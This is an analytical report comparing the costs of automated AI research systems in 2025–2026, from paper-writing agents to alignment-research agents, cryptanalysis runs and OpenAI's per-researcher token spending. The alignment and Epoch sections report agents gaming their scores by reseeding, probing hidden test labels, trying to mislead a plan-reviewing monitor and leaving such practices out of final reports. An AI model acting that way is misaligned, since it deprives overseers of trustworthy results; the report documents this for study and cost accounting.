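The figures so far are what researchers spent running their own systems. Kosmos, a system from 2025, is instead sold to customers by its developers at a price per run. *AppliedScientist* describes Kosmos as coordinating agents that analyse data and search the literature in parallel, with a shared model of their findings that keeps long sessions coherent. A run is one such session, so the unit also differs from that of the earlier figures.

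The price of a run can be higher than its cost if the price includes profit, customer support and a share of development, or lower if the company wants to attract users. The difference doesn't matter much to a laboratory deciding whether to buy a run, since the price is what it will pay. But readers can't tell from the price how many tokens or GPU-hours the work needed, and the price can change even if the system doesn't.

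Agent Laboratory's $2.33 is likewise the price OpenAI charged for using GPT-4o, which may be quite different from what OpenAI spent to run the model. When a company develops both the model and the research system, its own expense can differ from the list price.

The table covers only costs incurred. A dash means no figure is given for that item. Amounts are in dollars of the year shown.

| System and date | Unit | Model | Cost per unit | Tokens per unit | GPU-hours per unit | What the sum includes |
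|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, January 2025 | Paper on a given question | GPT-4o | $2.33 | – | – | Model fees |
| Agent Laboratory, January 2025 | Paper on a given question | o1-mini | $7.51 | – | – | Model fees |
| Agent Laboratory, January 2025 | Paper on a given question | o1-preview | $13.10 | – | – | Model fees |
| AgentRxiv, March 2025 | Paper towards a given goal | o3-mini | $3.11 reported; $2.30–2.33 from totals | – | None rented | Model fees, possibly including those for experiments |
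| AppliedScientist, 2026 | Five revisions of an existing paper | – | About $65 | – | 9 | Mostly model fees; processor time unclear |
| FARS, February–March 2026 | Paper on a topic the system chose | – | About $1,120 | 130 million | Up to about 400, from cluster size | Model fees and processors |

### What drives the spread

The effect of the model on cost is clearest in Agent Laboratory, where switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview, with everything else unchanged, raised the cost per paper 5.6-fold. But a FARS paper cost about 85 times as much as even the o1-preview paper.

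Processors explain part of the remaining gap. If they cost $133,000 of the FARS total, as in the estimate at $2 an hour, the tokens still cost about $317 per paper, or 24 times the o1-preview bill, so the FARS models must also have done far more work. Four agents prepare each proposal, and one of them argues against weak ideas. During the experiments, a separate agent reviews the plan for each item and sends it back until it is satisfactory. The writing stage checks every number against the saved results. These steps help explain why FARS used 130 million tokens per paper. By Anthropic's estimate for a research paper PDF, that is about as much text as 1,000 papers, though much of it was probably the same material sent again.

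The length of a run does not predict its model fees well. In Schmidgall and Moor's data, the slowest paper took 11.9 hours and the fastest about five minutes, a 137-fold difference, but the most expensive cost only 4.6 times as much as the cheapest. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for an experiment to finish, but a rented processor costs money for every hour the experiment runs. Run length therefore affects total cost much more for systems that train models.

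Revision rounds add cost more predictably. Five rounds cost $65, an average of $13 each, which is about the same as a complete Agent Laboratory paper with o1-preview. Later rounds may not be worth the money. *AppliedScientist* lists the scores after every round for ten randomly selected papers, and the fifth round did not produce a new best score for any of them. Seven of the ten ended below their best score, and two never scored higher than their original version. Stopping after four rounds would have saved roughly a fifth of the money without lowering any paper's best score, although ten papers are too few to establish a rule.

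The size of the experiments depends largely on the limits developers set. The AppliedScientist team selected only papers whose experiments could run on an ordinary processor or a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. FARS rejected ideas that didn't fit its computing budget, and it ran follow-up analyses only when the main experiment had supported the hypothesis. The reported costs therefore partly reflect budgets set in advance, and they don't show how much a larger experiment would cost.

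It is harder to tell whether the extra spending produced better papers. Tang and colleagues ran the same automated reviewer on the output of several systems. FARS papers averaged 5.00 out of 10, compared with 2.29 for the AI Scientist's Claude papers, which had cost about $9 each in model fees. But FARS had the advantage of newer models, from 2026, and the automated reviewer gave its papers much higher scores than human reviewers did. The human scores are also hard to compare across systems. Agent Laboratory's papers averaged between 3.5 and 4.0, slightly above the 3.23 for FARS, but the two groups of reviewers used different scales, and FARS's reviewers had to check the papers against the code and raw results.

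## What have automated alignment research studies cost?

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which agents running on its Claude models did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. It calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs) and reports their cost per hour of one agent's work, not per paper. The April study cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, for tokens and model training. The reported cost in the August study was about $4 per agent-hour, but that covers only model fees. Adding processors at 2026 rental prices raises it to between $5 and $14 for the main experiments and about $26 for the largest. Most prices reported in other automated safety studies are for much smaller jobs, such as about $1 for an agent to audit one model.

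### Nine agents and $18,000

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is about how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves when they would not always know the right answers. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. With a good training method, the strong model performs better than the weak one.

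The researchers measured this by the performance gap recovered (PGR). SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the study's published code, gives the formula:

**PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)**

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W were 60%, S 75% and C 80%, the PGR would be 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model is no more accurate than the weak model, and 1 means it is as accurate as it would be after training on correct labels.

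Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand. On the main task, judging which of two chat replies is better, their best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with an isolated workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. They chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97.

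Wen and colleagues put the total at roughly $18,000 "in compute and API calls". Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the same sum as token and model training expenses. For 800 agent-hours of work, that comes to $22.50 per hour, which both accounts report as $22, or $2,000 for each of the nine agents. The 800 hours average about 89 per agent, out of a possible 120 over five days.

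Neither account separates the cost of tokens from the cost of training, and the published code doesn't show the split either. SourcePulse describes a dashboard for tracking experiments and scores, but no record of spending. The agents can run on local machines or on ones rented from the cloud company RunPod. They trained small models of at most 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours, but Wen and colleagues don't say how many processors each agent had.

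The money could therefore have been split between GPUs and tokens in almost any proportion. At the October 2026 rental rate of $2.74 per hour for an H100, one GPU per agent would have cost about $2,200 over 800 agent-hours, leaving nearly $16,000 for tokens, or about $20 per agent-hour. Eight GPUs per agent would have cost about $17,500, leaving almost nothing for tokens.

### What the $18,000 bought

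The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so chose methods partly by their scores on the test itself. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only if agents were allowed no more than about ten across hundreds of hours.

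Other tricks depended on the task. In maths, where the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Both tricks bypassed the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of this gaming, so they used only the chat task for the main search and kept maths and coding for later tests. The $18,000 covers the chat search, so it probably excludes the earlier runs in which agents gamed the tasks.

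Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but the total doesn't include the time this took them. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have proposing them, but they don't give the hours.

After some tuning of its settings, the best method also worked on the other two tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still double the best human-tuned result. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding.

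The $18,000 has so far bought a method only for small models. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training system, on Claude Sonnet 4, and it raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78. By their account, nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method at that scale. They suspect they set up the trial poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the model. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

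### Ten alignment failures in August

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents the more practical job of training misbehavior out of models. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, a team of agents worked on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it.

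Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first survey the literature and write up earlier methods. A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then works in parallel for up to 48 hours, or less if its results stop improving. In each round, an agent reads the survey and the team's results so far, picks a method and writes a short paper describing it. One monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another checks that the paper matches the code. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia processor slightly newer than the H100. A separate program scores the result.

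A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers take the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall. In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on larger models.

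The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. This check could detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, but each drop was within the margin of error. Anyone who wanted to use these methods would have to pay for a more precise test.

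The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers found cheating in the records of 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plan. Some cases fall into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method. Detection relied partly on agents describing their actions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this might not work with future models.

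### What one August team could have cost

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 per hour in model fees. They mention this only in passing, to compare it with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, and give no total for a team or for the study. At $4 an hour, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960. This is an upper bound because a team could stop early.

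GPU time costs extra. The ten teams proposed an average of 160 methods each, and 30 minutes of training for each method comes to 80 GPU-hours per team. The researchers give no price for an H200, so the table uses two assumed hourly rates, the $2.74 for a rented H100 and $5, which is within the range AWS charges for an H100. All the sums are calculated from the study's figures, not reported by the researchers.

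| Expenses counted for one team | GPU-hours | Total at $2.74 | Total at $5 | Per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' model fees only | 0 | $960 | $960 | $4.00 |
| Fees and 30 minutes of training per method | 80 | $1,179 | $1,360 | $4.91–5.67 |
| Fees, training and 30 minutes of scoring per method | 160 | $1,398 | $1,760 | $5.83–7.33 |
| Fees and one GPU per agent for all 48 hours | 240 | $1,618 | $2,160 | $6.74–9.00 |
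| Fees and two GPUs per agent for all 48 hours | 480 | $2,275 | $3,360 | $9.48–14.00 |

The rows differ in what a laboratory would pay for. A laboratory that rents processors by the minute pays only while they are in use, but one that reserves them for the whole run also pays while the agents read and write code. The last row includes a second processor per agent, because the scoring program also has to run the trained model.

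If all ten teams worked for the full 48 hours, their fees came to $9,600, or about $6 per method. Half an hour of training adds $1.37 to $2.50. A method in this study is a complete experiment with a written description that contains no results, so it isn't equivalent to the papers other systems produce.

Much of this money brought only small improvements. On average across the ten teams, the best score reached about 80% of its final value after the first quarter of the methods. In a full-length run, that quarter would cost about $240 of the $960. The researchers also tested four methods per failure, taken from different points on the leaderboard, with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle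 of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Four methods per failure is weak evidence, but a buyer who cared about behaviour in conversation might have done nearly as well with a much shorter run.

### Why $22 and $4 do not show a fivefold fall

The April figure of $22 per agent-hour includes model training, which the August figure of $4 leaves out. The table above partly corrects for this difference. With processors included, an August agent-hour costs about $5 to $14, so the April figure is 1.6 to 4.6 times as high, rather than more than five times.

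The August researchers also ran two larger experiments, which show how much the hourly cost depends on hardware. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8, but each had eight H100s. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost $21.92 per agent-hour. If model fees were again $4 per agent-hour, the total would be about $26, more than in April.

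Model fees per hour may have fallen too, but the April total isn't enough to confirm it. If each April agent used only one H100, its model fees were about $20 an hour, and fees did fall to $4. But if its model fees were already $4 an hour, the remaining $18.50 would have paid for almost seven H100s.

A cheaper model is only one of several possible reasons for such a fall. The August agents could spend up to an hour of each round waiting for training and scoring, and they used no tokens while they waited. A round took 1.5 hours on average (160 methods in 240 agent-hours), so waiting may have filled much of the time. They also began each round in a new session with a file of notes, which limits how much old text the harness has to resend. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, let their agents organise the work as they liked and train models at any point.

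Agent-hours don't indicate how much research an agent did. The April agents spent 800 hours on one problem, while each August team had at most 240 hours for its own problem. The two studies also used different problems and scores, so their costs per result aren't comparable either. Measuring a change in cost would require running both generations of agents on the same problem and hardware, and reporting tokens and GPU-hours separately.

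### The runs behind the main results

The April figure covers only one of the study's two teams. The researchers also ran nine agents without giving them different starting directions, to see whether the directions helped. Those agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human-tuned score, well short of 0.97. If the second team worked for as long as the first, it would have cost about $18,000 more. The total also seems to leave out the "many development runs" that Wen and colleagues describe, which included trials of a fixed workflow that made the agents less effective. Nor does it seem to include the substantial effort they say they put into making the tasks hard to game, or the attempt to use a method in production training.

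The August study had many more additional runs. The researchers compared 30 runs in which the agents started from an experienced human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. An appendix indicates that each of these runs used a team of agents. The next table estimates the maximum cost of the largest parts of the study, assuming that every team of five worked for 48 hours with one GPU per agent, at the $4 and $2.74 rates throughout.

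| Part of the August study | Agent-hours | Model fees | GPU-hours | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten main teams | 2,400 | $9,600 | 2,400 | $6,576 |
| 60 runs to test human ideas | 14,400 | $57,600 | 14,400 | $39,456 |
| Two week-long runs on larger models | 4,032 | $16,128 | 32,256 | $88,381 |

On these assumptions, the ten main teams account for about $16,000 of about $218,000, or 7%. The true total for these three parts may be much lower, because teams could stop early and some of the 30 runs without human ideas may be main runs counted twice. But the experiments that tested the main results probably still cost several times as much as producing those results.

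In the run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted the winning method 80 hours before the end. They then submitted another 112 versions, none of them better. At the same rates, those 80 hours cost about $25,000. The researchers couldn't have known at the time that no better method would follow, but the result suggests that a rule for stopping early could save a good deal of money.

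The table also leaves out smaller comparisons. For jailbreaks, the researchers ran three teams of eight agents and let each team improve its score on only one benchmark. Those teams proposed 1,188 methods, trained and scored 453 of them, and found nothing that carried over to other benchmarks. The researchers also repeated a sycophancy run six times, each time removing some of the agents' freedom or equipment, and ran two searches that accepted only unusual ideas. They trained a model three times on each of the 30 human ideas.

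Language models also did much of the supporting work. The $4 appears to cover only a research agent, which would exclude the four literature agents, the two monitors that reviewed each method before training, the later search for cheating in all 1,601 records, and models that graded answers. Benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so a team submitting 160 methods to four benchmarks would produce about 128,000 answers. Simple rules could grade some of them, but if a model graded them all at an assumed half a cent each, grading would cost $640, two-thirds as much as the agents.

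Audits were a larger expense in the week-long runs, where the researchers scored 567 trained models in 548 conversations each, or about 311,000 conversations in total. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates safety-training conversations for 3.8 cents per successful conversation, using one model to attack, another to defend and two to judge. At that price, the audits would add almost $12,000, and longer conversations would cost more.

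To prepare the benchmarks, people had to read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate, checking that the answers were right and that the test measured the intended behaviour. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, they read roughly 2,000 items, not counting those from rejected candidates. This work doesn't have to be repeated for every run, but Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need replacing as models improve.

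Anthropic gives no price for its most ambitious experiment, in which a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sixty agent-hours at $4 an hour would cost $240, but the experiment also required training and auditing a frontier model more than 50 times, which must have cost far more. Anthropic calls the winning solution about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that ratio seems to compare the number of training examples, so it can't be read as a saving in dollars.

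### Prices in other automated safety studies

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study. In the closest work, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the research organisation Arcadia Impact describes three projects. In each run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings to a leaderboard. There is no published cost, but at the August rate of $4 per agent-hour, a run would cost $256 to $384 in model fees.

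Arcadia Impact's agents gamed their scores in familiar ways. In a project to write an evidence-based blog post, they found that the model judging their work scored inconsistently, so they kept resubmitting the same text to get a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. Dividing the bill by the number of submissions would give a low cost per submission, but the work was mostly repetition. In the most successful project, the agents reached the top score almost at once and, with nothing left to gain from the score, devised harder tests of their own.

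*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic agent that writes its own training examples to correct a safety failure. It reports about 50 to 60 types of example for each failure, with 40 queries of each type, and 30 rounds of adjusting the training, but no price. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) covers 12 automated runs, totaling 62 hours, that looked for ways to get AI players to cooperate. It identifies the Claude Opus 4.6 agent in charge as the largest expense, since that agent used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per round while each test of an idea used 5,000 to 10,000. The paper doesn't convert these token counts into dollars.

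Published prices are more common for audits, where an agent does one short job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent examines a model and its training data to find out whether someone has trained the model to be harmful. An audit with Claude Sonnet 4 took about 24 steps over several minutes and cost about $1. Giving the agent more steps and tools raised the price. The models it examined cost an average of $120 each to train through OpenAI's API. A researcher who had to train a model for every audit would therefore pay about $121 per experiment, and a cheaper auditing agent would hardly reduce that.

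*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an agent's check of one benchmark task cost about $0.60 on average, at list prices for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers sampled ten audits from each of six benchmarks, and the benchmark averages ranged from $0.40 to $0.80. They estimate that checking a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400, which is much less than the August study spent on agents.

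*SpecAlign* reports the lowest cost, 3.8 cents, but that is for a single training conversation rather than an experiment. About 2.5 cents of it goes to the two judging models, so checking a conversation costs roughly twice as much as producing it. The figure excludes the cost of conversations that failed.

Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, estimates that rerunning a paper's experiments on a newly released model costs between nothing and $5,000, depending on the paper. An undergraduate would start the experiments, leave them overnight and check the results. The group assumes that it has already replicated the paper once and has working code. Getting that far is often the hard part, because published code can be incomplete or differ from the paper's description. In the group's experience, writing up the results can take longer than the engineering.

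## What do AI companies and evaluators spend on larger research efforts?

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods, each of which took its researchers about $100,000 in model fees. Independent evaluators have tested research agents on much smaller budgets, typically a few thousand dollars per attempt, and none of those agents matched the human work they were competing with. OpenAI's best-known figure, that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in late 2026, measures use per person and can't be converted into a project cost without more information.

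### $100,000 for an attack on a signature scheme

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US government standard, but it was not yet in use. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and, by Anthropic's estimate, cost about $100,000 in API fees, which works out to roughly $1,670 per hour.

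One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, worked with the agents over a week. The researcher mostly advised them on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results. The $100,000 doesn't include the researcher's time. A full 40-hour week at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its August alignment study, would add $6,000.

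The second attack cost about the same, but people spent far more time on it. It targeted a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. A researcher built a harness, then let Mythos Preview work almost alone for about a week. The first runs produced nothing because the model kept concluding that the problem was impossible, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the $100,000 includes them. After that, the researcher sent only a few short messages, most of them telling the model to aim for something worth publishing. The agents wrote about one billion output tokens. If both figures cover the same runs, the cost was about $100 per million output tokens, including input.

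Checking the AES result took much longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, and Anthropic estimates that learning the cryptography, checking the claims and writing the paper took several hundred hours. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000, almost half as much as the model fees. The HAWK attack needed less checking because people can test it by running it in full on a computer. The AES attack would require an attacker to obtain 2<sup>105</sup> chosen encryptions, far more than is practical, so people had to check the mathematics.

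Neither sum is an average over everything Anthropic tried. Its researchers later found practical attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers, Serpent and LEA, the latter designed for low-power devices. They also made small improvements to attacks on three more algorithms. They give no cost for this work or for any searches that found nothing, and they describe the two published attacks as the strongest so far.

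### Thousands of dollars to look for a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper the model had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Each model had to propose ideas, write the code, run the training and decide what to try next.

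Owen and Bye describe the spending as thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, so fees for running the two models would be extra. An attempt that used its full allowance of 3,000 GPU-hours would cost $6,000 at $2 per hour, $8,220 at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 for a rented H100, and $20,640 at Amazon's on-demand price of $6.88.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But it also made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which the summary of the same name treats as no improvement.

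Both agents spent some of the GPU time repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely mentioned the practice, and Sol's didn't mention it. People therefore had to check every result to find out what the spending had achieved, and the GPU figure doesn't include that work.

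Epoch's whole evaluation also cost more than the two attempts because it included three other runs. Two tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, and the third gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result either. If all five runs had the same allowance, they could have used up to 15,000 GPU-hours, or $41,100 at $2.74 an hour.

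### A week of open-ended research on a $3,000 budget

Epoch's agents had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the agents' work as they would for a conference. They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables of data has learned to expect.

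Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model fees, a separate credit for GPUs, and a $60 credit for a paid paper-review service. The researchers who wrote the original papers helped set the budgets, which were meant to be enough for real progress on the question.

The personas agent used just over a third of its model budget, a little more than $1,000, and the agent working on tables used 41%, about $1,230. The model fees for each paper were about as high as the total machine cost of a FARS paper, about $1,120. Kirgis and colleagues also mention hundreds of GPU-hours, and every hundred would add $200 at $2 an hour.

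The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairs to rented GPUs that kept crashing. But they dropped their most promising ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up negative findings instead.

The agents left money unspent because of the same problem. Both could check their balances at any time, yet one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or resources would have changed the outcome, because the human reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the papers' reasoning, not to the amount of work. But they suspect that more reasoning within each model call would help. In two pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the papers were too poor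 to send to reviewers.

To see whether the harness was at fault, the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, using a setting that coordinates several agents. This time the system spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, nearly 100 hours before the time limit. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, and the draft had many of the same faults as the earlier ones.

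The two main runs and the repeat together cost about $5,300 in model fees. This total excludes the pilots and the largely unsuccessful attempt to have Claude Fable 5 improve the harness. It also excludes the researchers' work on the harness and the days experts spent on reviews. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because of the time these reviews took.

### OpenAI's $2,400 a day

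OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 of coding agents' work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Top researchers were by then using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

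A rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings in at most three months. This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which also values the tokens at API prices. A figure from August would be far too low for November, so any quoted figure needs its month.

The median is the member of OpenAI's research organisation who ranks in the middle by use of agents. In its September report, OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and says the data cover most but not all use of coding agents. The dollar value is based on list prices, not on what OpenAI itself spends, and excludes the cost of the processors that run the researchers' experiments.

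Calculating a project's cost from the daily figure would require at least three more numbers for each person: their own daily use, the days they worked, and the share of their use that went to the project. Suppose three people work on a project for 20 days. If each uses $2,400 in tokens a day, all for the project, the total is $144,000. If half of their use is for other work, the project total is $72,000. If one of the three uses $23,000 a day, all for the project, that person alone accounts for $460,000. These hypothetical cases are all compatible with a median of $2,400 a day.

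Multiplying the median by the number of staff doesn't give the total either, because a few heavy users account for much of it. In September, the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 each a day, which adds at least $700 to the average for the whole organisation. The next four-tenths used at least $600 each, which adds at least another $240. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, even if the lower half used nothing, while the median was just over $600.

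### Why agent counts and hours do not give a bill

For some of the largest efforts, the most widely quoted figures are the number of agents and the hours they took. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is at most about 880,000 agent-hours, since some agents may not have worked from start to finish.

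Knowing exactly how many hours a project took would not be enough to work out its cost. The table shows model fees for the 2026 projects by Anthropic and by Kirgis and colleagues, divided by the time each project took. These figures exclude GPU costs and human work.

| Project | Model | Model fees | Time taken | Fees per hour (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | 60 hours | $1,670 |
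| Attack on weakened AES | Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | About a week | About $600 |
| Paper on personas | Claude Opus 4.8 | Just over $1,000 | Up to 144 hours | About $7 |
| Paper on data in tables | Claude Opus 4.8 | About $1,230 | About 142 hours | About $9 |
| The same question, repeated | GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000 | Just over 48 hours | About $60 |

The two attempts at the question about tables had the same budget and deadline, but the second cost about seven times as much per hour. It used a different model at a different price, and a harness that ran several agents.

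The number of agents would explain part of the spread in spending if everyone counted them the same way, but a system that one developer counts as a single agent could be a dozen by another's count. Anthropic says only that several agents worked on HAWK together. Kirgis and colleagues call each of their systems an agent, although it could start others to read papers or review drafts. OpenAI's count of how many agents a researcher has running at once includes those that other agents started.

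The price of an agent-hour also varies widely. In Anthropic's August alignment study, it was about $4 in model fees. OpenAI doesn't report a price, but it can be roughly estimated from the company's September report. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or 24.8 hours, for every day of human work. If the average researcher used at least $940 a day at list prices, an agent-hour cost at least about $38. This assumes that the figures for agent work and spending cover the same people and days.

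At $4 an hour, 880,000 agent-hours would cost $3.5 million, and at $38 an hour, $33 million. If the average Navier–Stokes agent was active for only a tenth of the 88 hours, these totals would fall to about $350,000 and $3.3 million. None of these figures is an estimate of what OpenAI spent, because using 10,000 agents over 88 hours could have cost any of these amounts, or more if the model was more expensive or its agents rarely had to wait.

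If the model is named, a token count narrows the range of possible costs much more than knowing that agents ran for a week. The billion output tokens used for the AES attack would cost $40,000 at the late-2026 list price of Claude Fable 5.2, excluding input tokens.

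## How much does the bill depend on how tokens are priced?

The same tokens can produce bills that differ more than tenfold. In a 2026 project that used Claude to put research mathematics into computer-checked form, the tokens would have cost $13,681 at list prices, but the researchers paid about $1,200 for subscriptions. Without the discount for cached tokens, the list-price bill would have been roughly $78,000. Prices also change within months, so a dollar figure soon becomes hard to interpret unless its source also gives the model, date and number of tokens of each type.

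### One project, several bills

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system in which one agent directs many others in translating a paper's main theorems and proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers ran it on seven papers, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. The costs in the table are their token counts multiplied by that model's August 2026 list prices.

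| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 11.0 million | $5 | $55 |
| Output | 49.7 million | $25 | $1,243 |
| Cache reads | 14.7 billion | $0.50 | $7,350 |
| Remainder, mostly cache writes | – | $6.25 or $10 | $5,033 |
| Total | | | $13,681 |

Cache reads and writes together make up about nine-tenths of the bill. Cache reads are cached tokens, and cache writes are charges for storing text so that later calls can reuse it. The researchers included cache writes in their total but not in their published token counts, so the table's figure for cache writes is what remains of the total after the other charges are subtracted. A little of that remainder comes from other models, which the researchers used for a small part of the last two papers.

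The researchers actually paid for six months of a $200 plan. They attribute the gap to the difference in pricing, since the computing was the same.

They also tested Theo on 32 problems from a university mathematics competition. This used about $150 of their subscription, or just under $5 per problem. At list prices, it would have cost $939, or $29 per problem. Their comparison with other systems uses the $5 figure for Theo, but their $39 estimate for a system called Hilbert is based on list prices. Theo therefore appears to cost about an eighth as much as Hilbert, but at list prices it costs about three-quarters as much.

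The token counts also needed correcting for duplicate records. For one paper, the logs contained 8,514 records of 3,804 distinct messages. Pricing every record would have raised the calculated cost of that run from $438 to $1,141.

### Why an agent mostly pays for rereading

An agent's input grows with every step, because the harness resends the whole history and each action and its result add to it. If an agent starts with S tokens and its history grows by g tokens per step, the total input over n steps is:

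**nS + g × n(n − 1) ÷ 2**

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps more than doubles the input.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step it writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. The next table shows what this hypothetical run would cost at Anthropic's October 2026 rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which are $4 per million tokens for fresh input, $20 for output, $5 for cache writes and $0.20 for cache reads.

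| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
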